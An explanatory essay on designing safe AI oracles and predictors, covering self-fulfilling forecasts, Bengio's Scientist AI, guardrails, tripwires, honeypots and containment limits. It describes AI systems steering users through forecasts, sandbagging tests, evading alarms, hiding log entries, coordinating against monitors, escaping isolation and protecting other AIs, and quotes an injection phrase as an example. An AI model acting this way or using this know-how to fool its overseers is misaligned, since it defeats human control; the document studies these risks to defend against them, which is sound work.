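In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy on the chosen actions kept rising while the user stopped benefiting. Models trained to compete did not steer the user, and competition also removed most of the steering a model had already learned.

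The proofs assume that both oracles have the same information. In Hudson's experiments the method still worked when two forecasts from one model differed slightly, but nobody knows how well it would work with two very different oracles. People also have to describe their options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how enjoyable lunch would be at each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order, so the oracles could still influence the choice of dish. For a bank run, people would have to describe every combination of actions that thousands of customers might take.

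### Answering with a set

People consult an oracle to act on its answers, so Heitzig doesn't try to stop oracles from influencing them. Heitzig's concern is that the oracle can choose between several answers, any of which would come true if given. A capable system could use that choice to push the world in a direction it favours.

Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. The answer affects how much money her investors put in and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 10 per cent, the chance becomes 10 per cent. Forecasts of 80 and 90 per cent would also come true, but 80 is unstable. If the forecast is slightly lower, the chance starts to fall towards 10, and if it is slightly higher, the chance rises towards 90. Since all three forecasts would be accurate, the oracle determines the company's chance of success by choosing which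 one to announce.

Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The set has to stay correct after people have heard it, which is tricky to define. The natural requirement, that the true chance lies inside the set once the founder has heard it, still leaves the oracle a choice. The set containing only 10 per cent meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 90 per cent. "Between 0 and 100 per cent" always meets it but is useless.

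Heitzig therefore asks for more. The founder might hear a set C and decide to believe only part of it, such as the optimistic half. Write f(C′) for her true chance of success if she adopts the smaller set C′. The answer should contain every chance that could result from adopting some part of it, and nothing else:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Several sets may satisfy this equation, but one of them is contained in all the others. A larger set has more parts that the founder could adopt, so enlarging the set never removes a possible reaction. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a process with this property has a smallest fixed point, which here is the smallest set that satisfies the equation. Heitzig's oracle must always report that set, so it has nothing left to choose.

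A computer can build the set from the bottom up. It starts with the empty set, which means the oracle gives no answer. In Heitzig's example, the founder then has a 40 per cent chance of success, so the computer adds 40 to the set. If she heard "40 per cent", her chance would drop to about 31, so it adds 31 too. Hearing 31 would lower her chance to about 27. The computer must also check how she would react to combinations, such as "31 or 40". It continues until no new values appear, adding any values that the numbers approach. The final set covers everything from 10 to about 26 per cent, plus scattered values up to 40.

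That is awkward to tell a founder, so Heitzig also studies answers that must be unbroken ranges. Suppose a higher forecast never lowers her chances, and any reaction to a range is one that some single number in it would also provoke. The smallest range then runs from her chance without any answer to the fixed point she would reach by asking repeatedly. With these numbers, that is 10 to 40 per cent.

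Heitzig also proves that a smallest set always exists and is never empty. If the forecast has no influence, as with a question about rain, the set contains only the ordinary single probability. The answer is "between 0 and 100 per cent" only if no narrower set would satisfy the equation. A computer can find an approximate range in a limited number of steps by rounding the ends outwards. These theorems assume an oracle that already knows how people would react, and Heitzig reports no trial with a real AI.

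### What the founder loses

A range of 10 to 40 per cent leaves out the 90 per cent that a confident announcement could have brought about. Heitzig's defence is that a founder who starts at 40 wouldn't reach 90 by herself. Anyone who disagrees can use a second version, which has to include every number that would come true if announced, and here it answers "between 10 and 90 per cent". This treats all the possible futures alike, but it barely helps the founder decide whether to mortgage her house. After hearing it, she would have about a 41 per cent chance, almost the same as if she had never asked.

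Somebody still has to choose between a narrow answer that leaves out the best outcome and a wide one that is barely informative. The designers make this choice once, in advance and in public, which is much better than leaving it to the oracle case by case, but it still affects the founder.

A more serious weakness is that the range depends on the oracle's own estimates. Suppose it estimates that the founder would have a 79 per cent chance if she heard nothing. The answer is then "10 to 79 per cent". If it estimates 81 per cent instead, the answer is "81 to 90 per cent". An oracle that wanted the company to succeed could therefore give the higher range by raising one estimate by two points. This would be hard to catch, because people see only what follows the answer they were given and can't check the oracle's estimates of how they would have reacted to the others. Heitzig lists how to estimate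 these reactions as an open question.

Heitzig would split the work between a neural network, which only estimates reactions and is scored on accuracy, and a separate program, which computes the set. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor estimates the consequences of releasing each possible answer, and separate code chooses among the fixed points by written criteria that people can inspect, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If there is no fixed point, the code can pick the answer closest to one. Heitzig offers the smallest set as a more neutral criterion for this step. Under either criterion, a predictor with aims of its own could still influence the outcome through its estimates, so the choice is outside the AI's control only if training has given the predictor no such aims.

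## Can a predictor be trained so that it has no goals of its own?

Most oracle designers assume that the AI may already have goals, and try to contain it or arrange its rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing people. Scientist AI, a research programme that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads at the Montreal non-profit LawZero, aims instead to train a predictor that never acquires preferences about what happens in the world. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested".

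In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Bengio compared a predictor without goals to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether people use it wisely or stupidly. He thinks earlier researchers ran into trouble because they assumed that developers would have to reward an oracle for making good predictions in the future. Such an oracle could gain by lying now if the lie brought it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. This criticism fits an oracle that maximises its accuracy over many years, but it fits the counterfactual oracle less well because that oracle's reward never depends on anyone reading its answer. Even with a counterfactual oracle, designers have to hope that training produces a system that pursues only the reward they chose.

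Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two stages of today's training. A language model first learns to imitate text by people, who often write to persuade, flatter or get something. Developers then reward it for answers that users approve of. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, cite AI systems that broke safety rules to protect other AIs as evidence that imitation can pass on human drives. Protecting other AIs didn't help with the user's task, but it resembles the way people often protect their own kind. This evidence is suggestive but doesn't rule out other causes. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, also cites recent incidents in which agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

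### Recording who said what

The first step, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, is to rewrite the training data. For example, the sentence "Our product is safe" on a company's website becomes "Company X stated on 3 May that its product is safe", which is true even if the product is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues keep the plain factual form for direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven statements, and treat nearly everything else as something somebody said.

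Training then pushes the system to explain why the company made its claim. The product may be safe, or the company may be hiding a fault. Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider the truth of the claim as one possible explanation, so it has to estimate how likely the product is to be safe even if nobody recorded the answer. After training, people can ask it about the factual statement "The product is safe". An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it may instead answer with what a person would write.

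In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet full of text claiming that the Earth is flat. They expect a model that imitates this text to repeat the claim unless its developers correct it later, whereas a system that learns from contextualized records would learn more about the people who make the claim. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, objected that current models rarely endorse conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed but said they do pick up biases that most people share. Contextualization may therefore help most with errors that few writers contradict.

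### What the Predictor estimates

The core of the system is a neural network that Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor. It takes a statement and some context and outputs the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from combining a starting estimate, called the prior, with the evidence.

Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. One in five drugs of this kind works. Companies announce success for 95 per cent of the drugs that work and 50 per cent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such drugs, companies announce success for 190 of the 200 that work and 400 of the 800 that don't. The probability that the drug works, given the announcement, is therefore 190 ÷ 590, or about 32 per cent.

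Suppose an independent trial finds an improvement, which happens with 80 per cent of working drugs and 10 per cent of useless ones. That leaves 152 working drugs and 40 useless ones, so the probability that the drug works rises to 152 ÷ 192, or about 79 per cent. If a thousand websites then copy the company's announcement, that probability does not change, provided they would have copied it whether or not the drug worked. A system that only imitated the websites would sound much more confident.

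The exact calculation would weigh every possible explanation of the whole dataset, giving shorter explanations a higher prior probability. No computer can do this, so the Predictor approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it reports the resulting probability without adjusting it for its effect on the reader. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or incomplete.

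For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes sets of intermediate statements such as "The trial was large enough to detect an effect". The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement and averages over several sets to reach its answer. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the Explainer to an untrusted prover and the Predictor to a trusted verifier, so the Explainer can propose misleading arguments without doing harm. The comparison is limited because Lean's kernel, a proof checker, is a small program that people can read, while the Predictor is a large neural network.

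Bengio and colleagues prove that if the Predictor converges on the posterior, cases where it is confident but the posterior is not become vanishingly rare. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) concludes that the Predictor may answer "unknown" to something it could have worked out, but people can trust it when it is confident. This helps safety because operators can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. However, the result holds only as data and computing power grow without limit, and even then a few confident errors could remain.

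### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, the effects of a system's answers on the world never influence how developers update or select it. Developers can't reward the Predictor for pleasing users, or for a forecast that comes true after they release it. They can train it to predict what would happen if people read a certain answer, but they may penalise it only for departing from the posterior, never for what people then do. Developers can add any results they later observe to the data for a separate training run.

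The rule also covers choices developers make outside the training code. Suppose a company trains ten versions of the Predictor, releases them all and keeps the one with the most loyal users. The company has then selected a version for its effect on people, even if each version learned only from old records. A company with customers may find this part of the rule hard to obey.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, illustrated by a number that goes up or down by one at every step. The AI publishes a forecast of the chance that the number will go up next, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the actual chance. An AI that preferred the number 5 could forecast 75 per cent whenever the number was below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. The number would then drift towards 5, and every forecast would be accurate.

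To rule this out, they imagine a mirror image of this world, with up and down swapped. The prior assigns the two worlds equal probability, so an AI with no preference between them must give mirror-image forecasts. If it forecasts a 75 per cent chance of moving up from 3, it must forecast a 75 per cent chance of moving down from −3. The AI that steers towards 5 fails this test, because it forecasts a move up from both. An AI that steers towards 0 passes, since 0 is its own mirror image, so the condition excludes only some kinds of steering.

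Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior meets this condition. They don't expect a half-trained Predictor to meet it, because ordinary mistakes are rarely symmetrical, so they require only that the training process tre
s mirror-image Predictors alike. They admit that this requirement is hard to test from outside, and they haven't settled exactly how it relates to the simpler rule against feedback.

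### Withholding risky answers

Before the system releases an answer, separate code asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm H would be if people received the answer and if they didn't. The system withholds the answer if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) and α is a threshold that people choose. A threshold of 0.69 withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm. If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 3 per cent, the difference is about 1.12, so the system withholds it. If the probability would rise only to 1.5 per cent, the difference is about 0.41, and the system releases the answer. This guardrail makes sense only if silence is safe, which depends on having something harmless to do instead.

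People can describe H in ordinary language. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this is a big advantage over safety methods that need a mathematical definition of harm, which he considers essentially impossible to write for anything involving people. If a description is ambiguous, the Predictor should give some weight to each reading, which makes a refusal more likely. But somebody still has to choose the right harms to ask about, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question and leave unresolved.

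A limit on the risk from each answer doesn't limit the total risk. If 100 answers each raised the odds of harm by 5 per cent and the increases multiplied, the odds would rise about 130-fold, even though the guardrail would have passed every answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment, and assume that a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would stay within it. Developers would have to check that assumption for each use.

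The guardrail also depends on the Predictor, whose answers it screens. If the Predictor underestimates the harm from its own answer, the guardrail lets the answer through. The safety argument therefore requires showing that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that makes such errors in a harmful pattern.

### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail, its answers would raise the odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than the second limit. They prove that at every stage of training,

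probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R and C are defined over groups of Predictors with about the same loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. R is the largest share of randomly initialised networks within any one group that would be dangerous. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group.

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies. The bound holds because the dangerous share in each group is, by definition, at most C × R, so the average over all the groups can't be higher. The hard part is showing that R and C are small.

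They argue that R is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If one in 100 Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio makes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 such moves to win, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

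These calculations depend mostly on the assumption that errors are independent. A Predictor that generally underestimates slow psychological harm might approve all 10,000 replies because of one flaw, which is far more likely than 10,000 separate errors. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. They also acknowledge that such failures could be far less rare if harmful errors lined up with changes to the network that barely affect its loss.

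They argue that C is small because the training signal never depends on consequences. Training could therefore favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for instance if they shared some feature that training does favour.

The table shows how much of the wider argument rests on proof.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior meets the mirror-image condition | Proved |
| A dangerous Predictor has a probability of at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite |
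| Confident errors become rare as the Predictor converges on the posterior | Proved |
| The Predictor does converge on the posterior | Assumed |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | Argued |
| R and C are small | Argued |
| The guardrail would be strict enough with a perfect Predictor | Assumed |
| Nobody has rigged the data or the prior | Assumed |

A simpler result does not require C to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the whole system becomes as safe as a perfect Predictor with the same guardrail. But this result does not cover a Predictor whose training stopped early, as all real training does.

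Accuracy and safety both improve as the Predictor in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) approaches the posterior. Until it gets close, a cautious operator has to withhold more answers, including good ones, so the paper's conclusion that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety is too strong for a real system.

### Harms outside the theorem

The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover a terrorist who asks an honest Predictor for help, although the guardrail might block the request. It also doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing evidence. If two medicines are deadly in combination but nothing in the data suggests this, even a perfect Predictor would predict that the combination is safe. That Predictor wouldn't count as dangerous under the theorem, which measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm.

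Bengio and colleagues also exclude larger agents that use the Predictor, groups of Predictors that interact, and questions that attackers design to cause errors. Contextualization may help with some attacks. If a web page contains the sentence "Ignore your previous instructions", the system would record that the page contains it and would have no reason to obey it. This defence is plausible, but attackers could still target the software that does the recording.

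### Could goals appear anyway?

One worry is that a system can't learn from human text without absorbing human goals. To predict what a fraudster will write, the Predictor has to represent the fraudster's plans in some detail. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an agent is different from being one. They also say the Predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

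The distinction is sound, but users could undo it with their questions. Someone could ask what an expert chemist would do next to make an illegal drug, then follow the answers one by one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest barring the public from asking how agents behave. That would also block many harmless questions, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates.

Goals could also arise if the network generalises in an unexpected way. For example, it might develop an internal planning process that forecasts accurately during training but serves some other aim later. Bengio and colleagues reply that their argument covers such a process whatever its origin, because it would have to make many coordinated errors to cause the harms they consider. They add that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into words, where people might notice an agent's plans.

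This reply is weaker if a few errors are enough to cause harm. A single error might be enough to approve a program with a hidden back door. Suppose training includes a million safety questions and a Predictor gives a disastrously wrong answer to 100 of them. If each wrong answer adds at most 1 to the total loss, the average loss rises by at most 0.0001, so training does little to remove the problem. Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to make up a minimum share of the training, but their theorem is meant for harm that takes many errors or very large ones.

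"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting a system to report what it has represented internally. Bengio and colleagues solve it only in part. They can ask about anything that the network can express in language, but the network might also contain information that never appears in a statement.

### Does rarity survive training?

Even if dangerous Predictors are extremely rare among random networks, their rarity alone does not prevent training from producing one. Almost no random network can forecast the weather or prove a theorem, yet training finds networks that can.

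Bengio and colleagues answer that training finds good forecasters because it rewards accuracy, and no similar signal leads to dangerous ones. This does differ from how developers train today's agents, which they reward for achieving things. But the features that make a network accurate might also make it more likely to be dangerous. A general ability to plan, for instance, would help it forecast what people will do and pursue any aim it had. Having that ability doesn't give it an aim, so this argument is a reason to doubt that C is small but doesn't prove that it is large.

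Nobody can calculate R or C for a real network. R is especially hard to estimate because it compares networks with equally low loss, and a random network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within a narrow range of losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none might only mean that researchers hadn't looked in the right places. For C, researchers could test whether information that training uses, such as the size of the updates, helps to identify harmful networks among those with the same loss.

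### A predictor that is part of the world

When a forecast could make itself come true, as with the bank run, the Predictor only estimates the effect of each possible answer, and separate code chooses which answer to release.

The system still has to predict how people would react to forecasts it has never released. Bengio and colleagues assume that the causes that will operate in the future also operated in the past, so the Predictor might learn from how customers reacted to warnings by human economists. But customers may react very differently to an AI that has been right for ten years. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

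### The missing first step

The whole argument depends on contextualization, which requires software that can sort trillions of words into facts and claims. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but offer no finished algorithm. Their main safeguard is to treat a statement as a claim unless there is a strong reason to treat it as a fact. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors shouldn't make much difference.

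The harder problem is that nearly all the certain facts come from mathematics, computing and science, while many important questions are about people, such as why a war began, which a historian can't prove. Bengio expects the Predictor to learn the factual form from theorems and program outputs, then apply it to politics and psychology. If it can't, he expects it to give uncertain answers, which would be safe but not very useful.

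It could also fail less safely. A statement in factual form, such as "The drug is safe", might gradually come to mean "Experts would say that the drug is safe". The two usually agree, so tests might not show the difference until experts were wrong. In 2025, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning as the hardest part of the programme. He and his colleagues argue that a distorted meaning would fit the data less well across translations, paraphrases and measurements, and propose tests that compare closely related statements.

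### Few experiments so far

There seem to be few experiments, and Bengio and colleagues report none. The one experiment in LawZero's *Research*, a list of the organisation's work, used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. A model might therefore be able to detect when developers are training it, but the experiment didn't test the Predictor.

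Bengio described two kinds of planned tests to 80,000 Hours. LawZero could train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It could also take a larger existing model, continue training it with the new method, and measure whether the model deceives people less. The second approach is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies because the model doesn't start from random weights.

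Bengio also said that LawZero had found in its early work that most openly available models scored worse on standard tests after even a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether the new method reduces a model's abilities. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article, still described the system as under construction on 10 November 2026.

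### A guardrail for agents, and a part of them

In 2026, Bengio planned to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate code would compare these estimates with preset limits and then allow the patch, block it or ask a person.

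Companies already monitor their AI agents with other AI, commonly either a small model or a large language model. Bengio warns that a small model may be too weak to understand what a capable agent is doing, and that a large language model may have the same hidden goals as the agent. A disinterested Predictor would at least be more independent of the agent it monitors.

It isn't clear how capable this judge would have to be. Bengio said at LawZero's launch that the judge should be "at least as smart" as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He later told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power because predicting harm is a more specialised task. That is plausible for an agent that deletes files, but less so for one that proposes an unfamiliar chemical process, since the guardrail would need to understand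 the chemistry to recognise the danger.

Companies mostly want agents, so Bengio also plans to build one around the Predictor. The system would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, then choose an action with a high probability. Wiblin pointed out that critics once argued against oracles because they are so easy to turn into agents. Bengio now treats this ease as an advantage.

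An agent that searches for the best action can also find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. If it considers 10,000 harmful shortcuts and the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000, about ten would get through, and the agent may choose one because it achieves the goal so well. Bengio proposes training a single network both to propose actions and to estimate their harm, and keeping the search away from actions whose harm the network can't estimate reliably. This should help if the network's uncertainty is high where its estimates are wrong, but a confident mistake could still get through.

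Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The theorem he and his colleagues have published covers only the Predictor, and they leave the safety case for agents to future work.

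## What should trip an alarm, and what should happen next?

If a harmful action gets past the checks on an AI's plans and answers, a tripwire may still stop the system in time. A tripwire has four parts: a signal it measures, a threshold at which it fires, an automatic response, and a rule for who may restart the system.

Suppose a laboratory expects an AI agent to send no more than 1 gigabyte of data a day. The signal is the amount of data leaving the computer, the threshold is 1 gigabyte, and the response is to cut the connection and freeze the agent. Two engineers from outside the project must then agree before anyone restarts it.

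Each part can fail separately. The agent might use a channel that nobody measures, or a stolen password might be too small to exceed the threshold. The response might be too slow. If data is leaving at 100 megabytes a second and a guard needs five minutes to approve a shutdown, another 30 gigabytes will get out. And if the project team can restart the agent without anyone else's approval, it may do so to meet a deadline before finding out what happened.

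### What an alarm can measure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, listed three kinds of trigger in its 2015 document *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*: unexpected use of computing resources, self-modification beyond set limits, and a change in some measure of general ability.

Resource use is the easiest trigger to measure, because operating systems already track memory and network traffic. Engineers don't need to know anything about the AI's goals to see that a program that should be offline is sending data. Such alarms are worth having even when the AI is boxed, because isolation can fail. According to the independent evaluator METR, AI agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated for an evaluation reached an outside company in July 2026.

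To detect self-modification, engineers can compute a short fingerprint of the AI's program files every minute and compare it with the original, since changing even one character changes the fingerprint. This doesn't work for a system that constantly changes because it learns on the job. It also doesn't detect the case Omohundro described, in which the system builds a second agent without changing its own code.

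A jump in ability is the hardest trigger to measure. It requires a test that covers the abilities that matter, and a system with a motive to avoid alarms could deliberately do badly on it.

The survey mostly poses questions for researchers, and some of them point to weaknesses that are easy to overlook. One question is whether an AI could hide entries in its own log files by adding control characters, which change what a person sees on the screen. If it could, the alarm should take its readings from equipment the AI doesn't control. Another question is how to shut down a system that runs on many machines, because stopping 999 of 1,000 computers would leave the AI running on the last one. The survey also warns that developers may not adopt an alarm that slows their system down.

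### Honeypots and second opinions

Operators can also tempt the AI with a honeypot, which is a fake opportunity to misbehave. For example, a file might seem to contain the password for an internet connection but only set off an alarm. Honeypots tend to cause few false alarms because an honest system rarely has a reason to touch them.

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, discusses honeypots and asking several oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so oracles that lie independently are unlikely to agree, and a disagreement can serve as the alarm. Suppose two oracles each independently give a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, picked at random from the same 100 wrong answers. The chance that both give the same wrong answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

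Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that these methods would work against a superintelligence, which might recognise the trap or find a way to coordinate with the other oracles. If the AI leaves the password file alone, it may be well behaved or it may have guessed that the file is fake. Agreement between oracles is also ambiguous if they are copies of one program, because copies share faults. In the example, two identical copies would give the same wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, 1,000 times as often as independent oracles would. Both methods are more useful against a system that isn't yet clever enough to suspect a test. If such a system touches a honeypot, people get an early and fairly clear warning.

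### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it fires if the danger it detects is rare. Suppose an AI completes a million runs, of which 10 are dangerous. The alarm detects 99 per cent of the dangerous runs and fires on 0.1 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Alarm fires | about 10 | about 1,000 |
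| Alarm stays silent | about 0.1 | about 998,990 |

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. If each takes half an hour to investigate, the 1,010 alarms will keep one person busy for about three months. An operator who investigates 50 of them has a 61 per cent chance of finding only false alarms, and may reasonably start to close them after a quick look. If tired operators wrongly dismiss half of the real alarms, the share of dangerous runs that anyone stops falls from 99 per cent to about 50, although the alarm works as well as before.

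One remedy is to pass every flagged run to a second test. If the second test is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it reduces the 1,000 false alarms to one and keeps almost all the real ones. But mistakes are often related. Any test may flag a harmless job just because it is unusually long and complicated, or miss a well-disguised attack.

Laboratories can also test their operators. The 2015 survey suggests staging a critical situation that the operator believes is real and observing what the operator decides. If a laboratory planted 100 fake emergencies among its ordinary alarms over a year, it would learn how many of the fakes its staff dismissed.

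A less disruptive response also helps. Stopping every flagged run prevents about 10 disasters but causes about 1,000 needless stops, so it is worthwhile if a disaster is at least 100 times as bad as a needless stop. That condition is easy to meet if a stop wastes a minute of computing time, and much harder to meet if it shuts down a hospital's records.

Anthropic uses a mild response in some of its products. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how a user whose request sets off one of the company's automatic classifiers visibly gets a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had at first planned to make its changes without telling the user in one narrow set of cases, requests that could help develop frontier AI models, but it reversed this within 48 hours after strong criticism. A visible response is more honest, and it lets users complain about false alarms, which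 gives the developer a way to count them.

### Training an alarm into silence

If developers respond to a real alarm by retraining the system until the alarm stops, they may hide the fault instead of removing it. Suppose an agent tries to copy its own files to another computer, and an alarm fires when it sends more than 1 gigabyte a day. If training penalises the agent for each alarm, the agent can avoid the penalty by no longer copying files or by copying half a gigabyte a day. The penalty is zero in both cases, so it doesn't push training towards the agent that stops copying.

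Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a system, 100 of them dangerous, and an alarm detects 99 of those. If the developer throws the 99 away, one dangerous version is left. If the developer retrains them instead, and a third learn to avoid the alarm while the rest become safe, 34 dangerous versions are left and the alarm detects none of them. These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the true ones in advance. The developer can't use the alarm to measure them after retraining either, because it no longer distinguishes the dangerous versions from the safe ones.

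It is safer for developers to find out why the alarm fired before changing anything, and to keep some alarms out of training. They can then check a retrained system with an alarm that has never affected it. But a reserved alarm becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between fixes. If they try 50 fixes and keep the one that doesn't set off the alarm, they have selected a system for not setting it off, even though they never trained it to do so. Before restarting a system, developers should therefore have to explain the fault as well as check that the alarm stays silent.

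### Capability thresholds as slow tripwires

In 2026, AI developers' safety frameworks also contained tripwires that work over weeks or months, called capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. The developer tests each new model for that ability and, if the model has it, must add safeguards or hold the model back.

Anthropic has a threshold of this kind called CB-2. MCNAIR explains in a review of the company's tests that a model crosses this threshold if it can replace the extremely specialised experts a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not do this, and in November 2026 it made the same judgement about the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.2.

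The signal here is mostly human judgement. According to MCNAIR, the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 rests largely on tests in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. It failed to show good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that a multiple-choice exam would miss, but they are slow, and the model's failure is reassuring only if the testers were skilled and the model was performing at its full ability.

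The response can be less drastic than a shutdown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the general-use version, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Suppose a score of 70 marks the danger level and the last three models scored 30, 36 and 42. A developer who extends the trend will expect the next four models to stay below 70. If the next one scores 75, the test will detect this only after the model exists, when employees may already have been using it for weeks. The test will miss a jump in any ability it doesn't cover. Large jumps do happen. In April, Anthropic's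 *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks.

These tripwires also differ from a circuit breaker because the company that sets the threshold can move it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a leading laboratory to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that falls below it. This flexibility may improve individual decisions, but it removes much of the point of a commitment, because outsiders then have to trust the company's judgement when it has the most to lose by stopping.

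### No program can detect every harmful program

We can't fully solve these problems by replacing warning signs with a checker that reads an AI's code and works out in advance whether it will ever do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no such checker can be right about every program.

Their proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose someone claims to have a program H that can. A programmer can then write a program G that runs H on G's own code. G is written to run forever if H predicts that it will stop, and to stop if H predicts that it will run forever, so H is wrong about G either way.

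To extend this to harm, take any program T and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs T in isolation, where T can't affect anything.
2. If T stops, it does something harmful.

The new program is harmful exactly when T halts, so a checker that could always detect harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses the same reasoning against a verifier that reads an AI model's code to determine whether the model is aligned.

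Such a program can be short and easy to read. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is true, but nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so watching the program for years would not show whether it is safe.

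Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. This conclusion goes further than the theorem alone, because they assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and require a checker that handles every case.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputes both steps. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could also design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, and write its code in a form that is easier to check.

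This reply is right about the mathematics, but it is only limited reassurance about today's AI. CSER acknowledges that a program can be predictable in principle but far too complicated for anyone to predict in practice. A language model with billions of numerical weights is much harder to analyse than a program written to be checked.

### Refusing whatever the checker cannot clear

A checker can be useful without giving the right verdict on every program. It can allow the programs it can prove safe and refuse all the others, even if some of them are harmless. Such a checker would refuse the Goldbach program.

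Pérez-Acle describes this in terms of three sets of programs. P contains every program that is safe, O contains the programs that the checker is obliged to allow, and A contains the programs it actually allows. The checker does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

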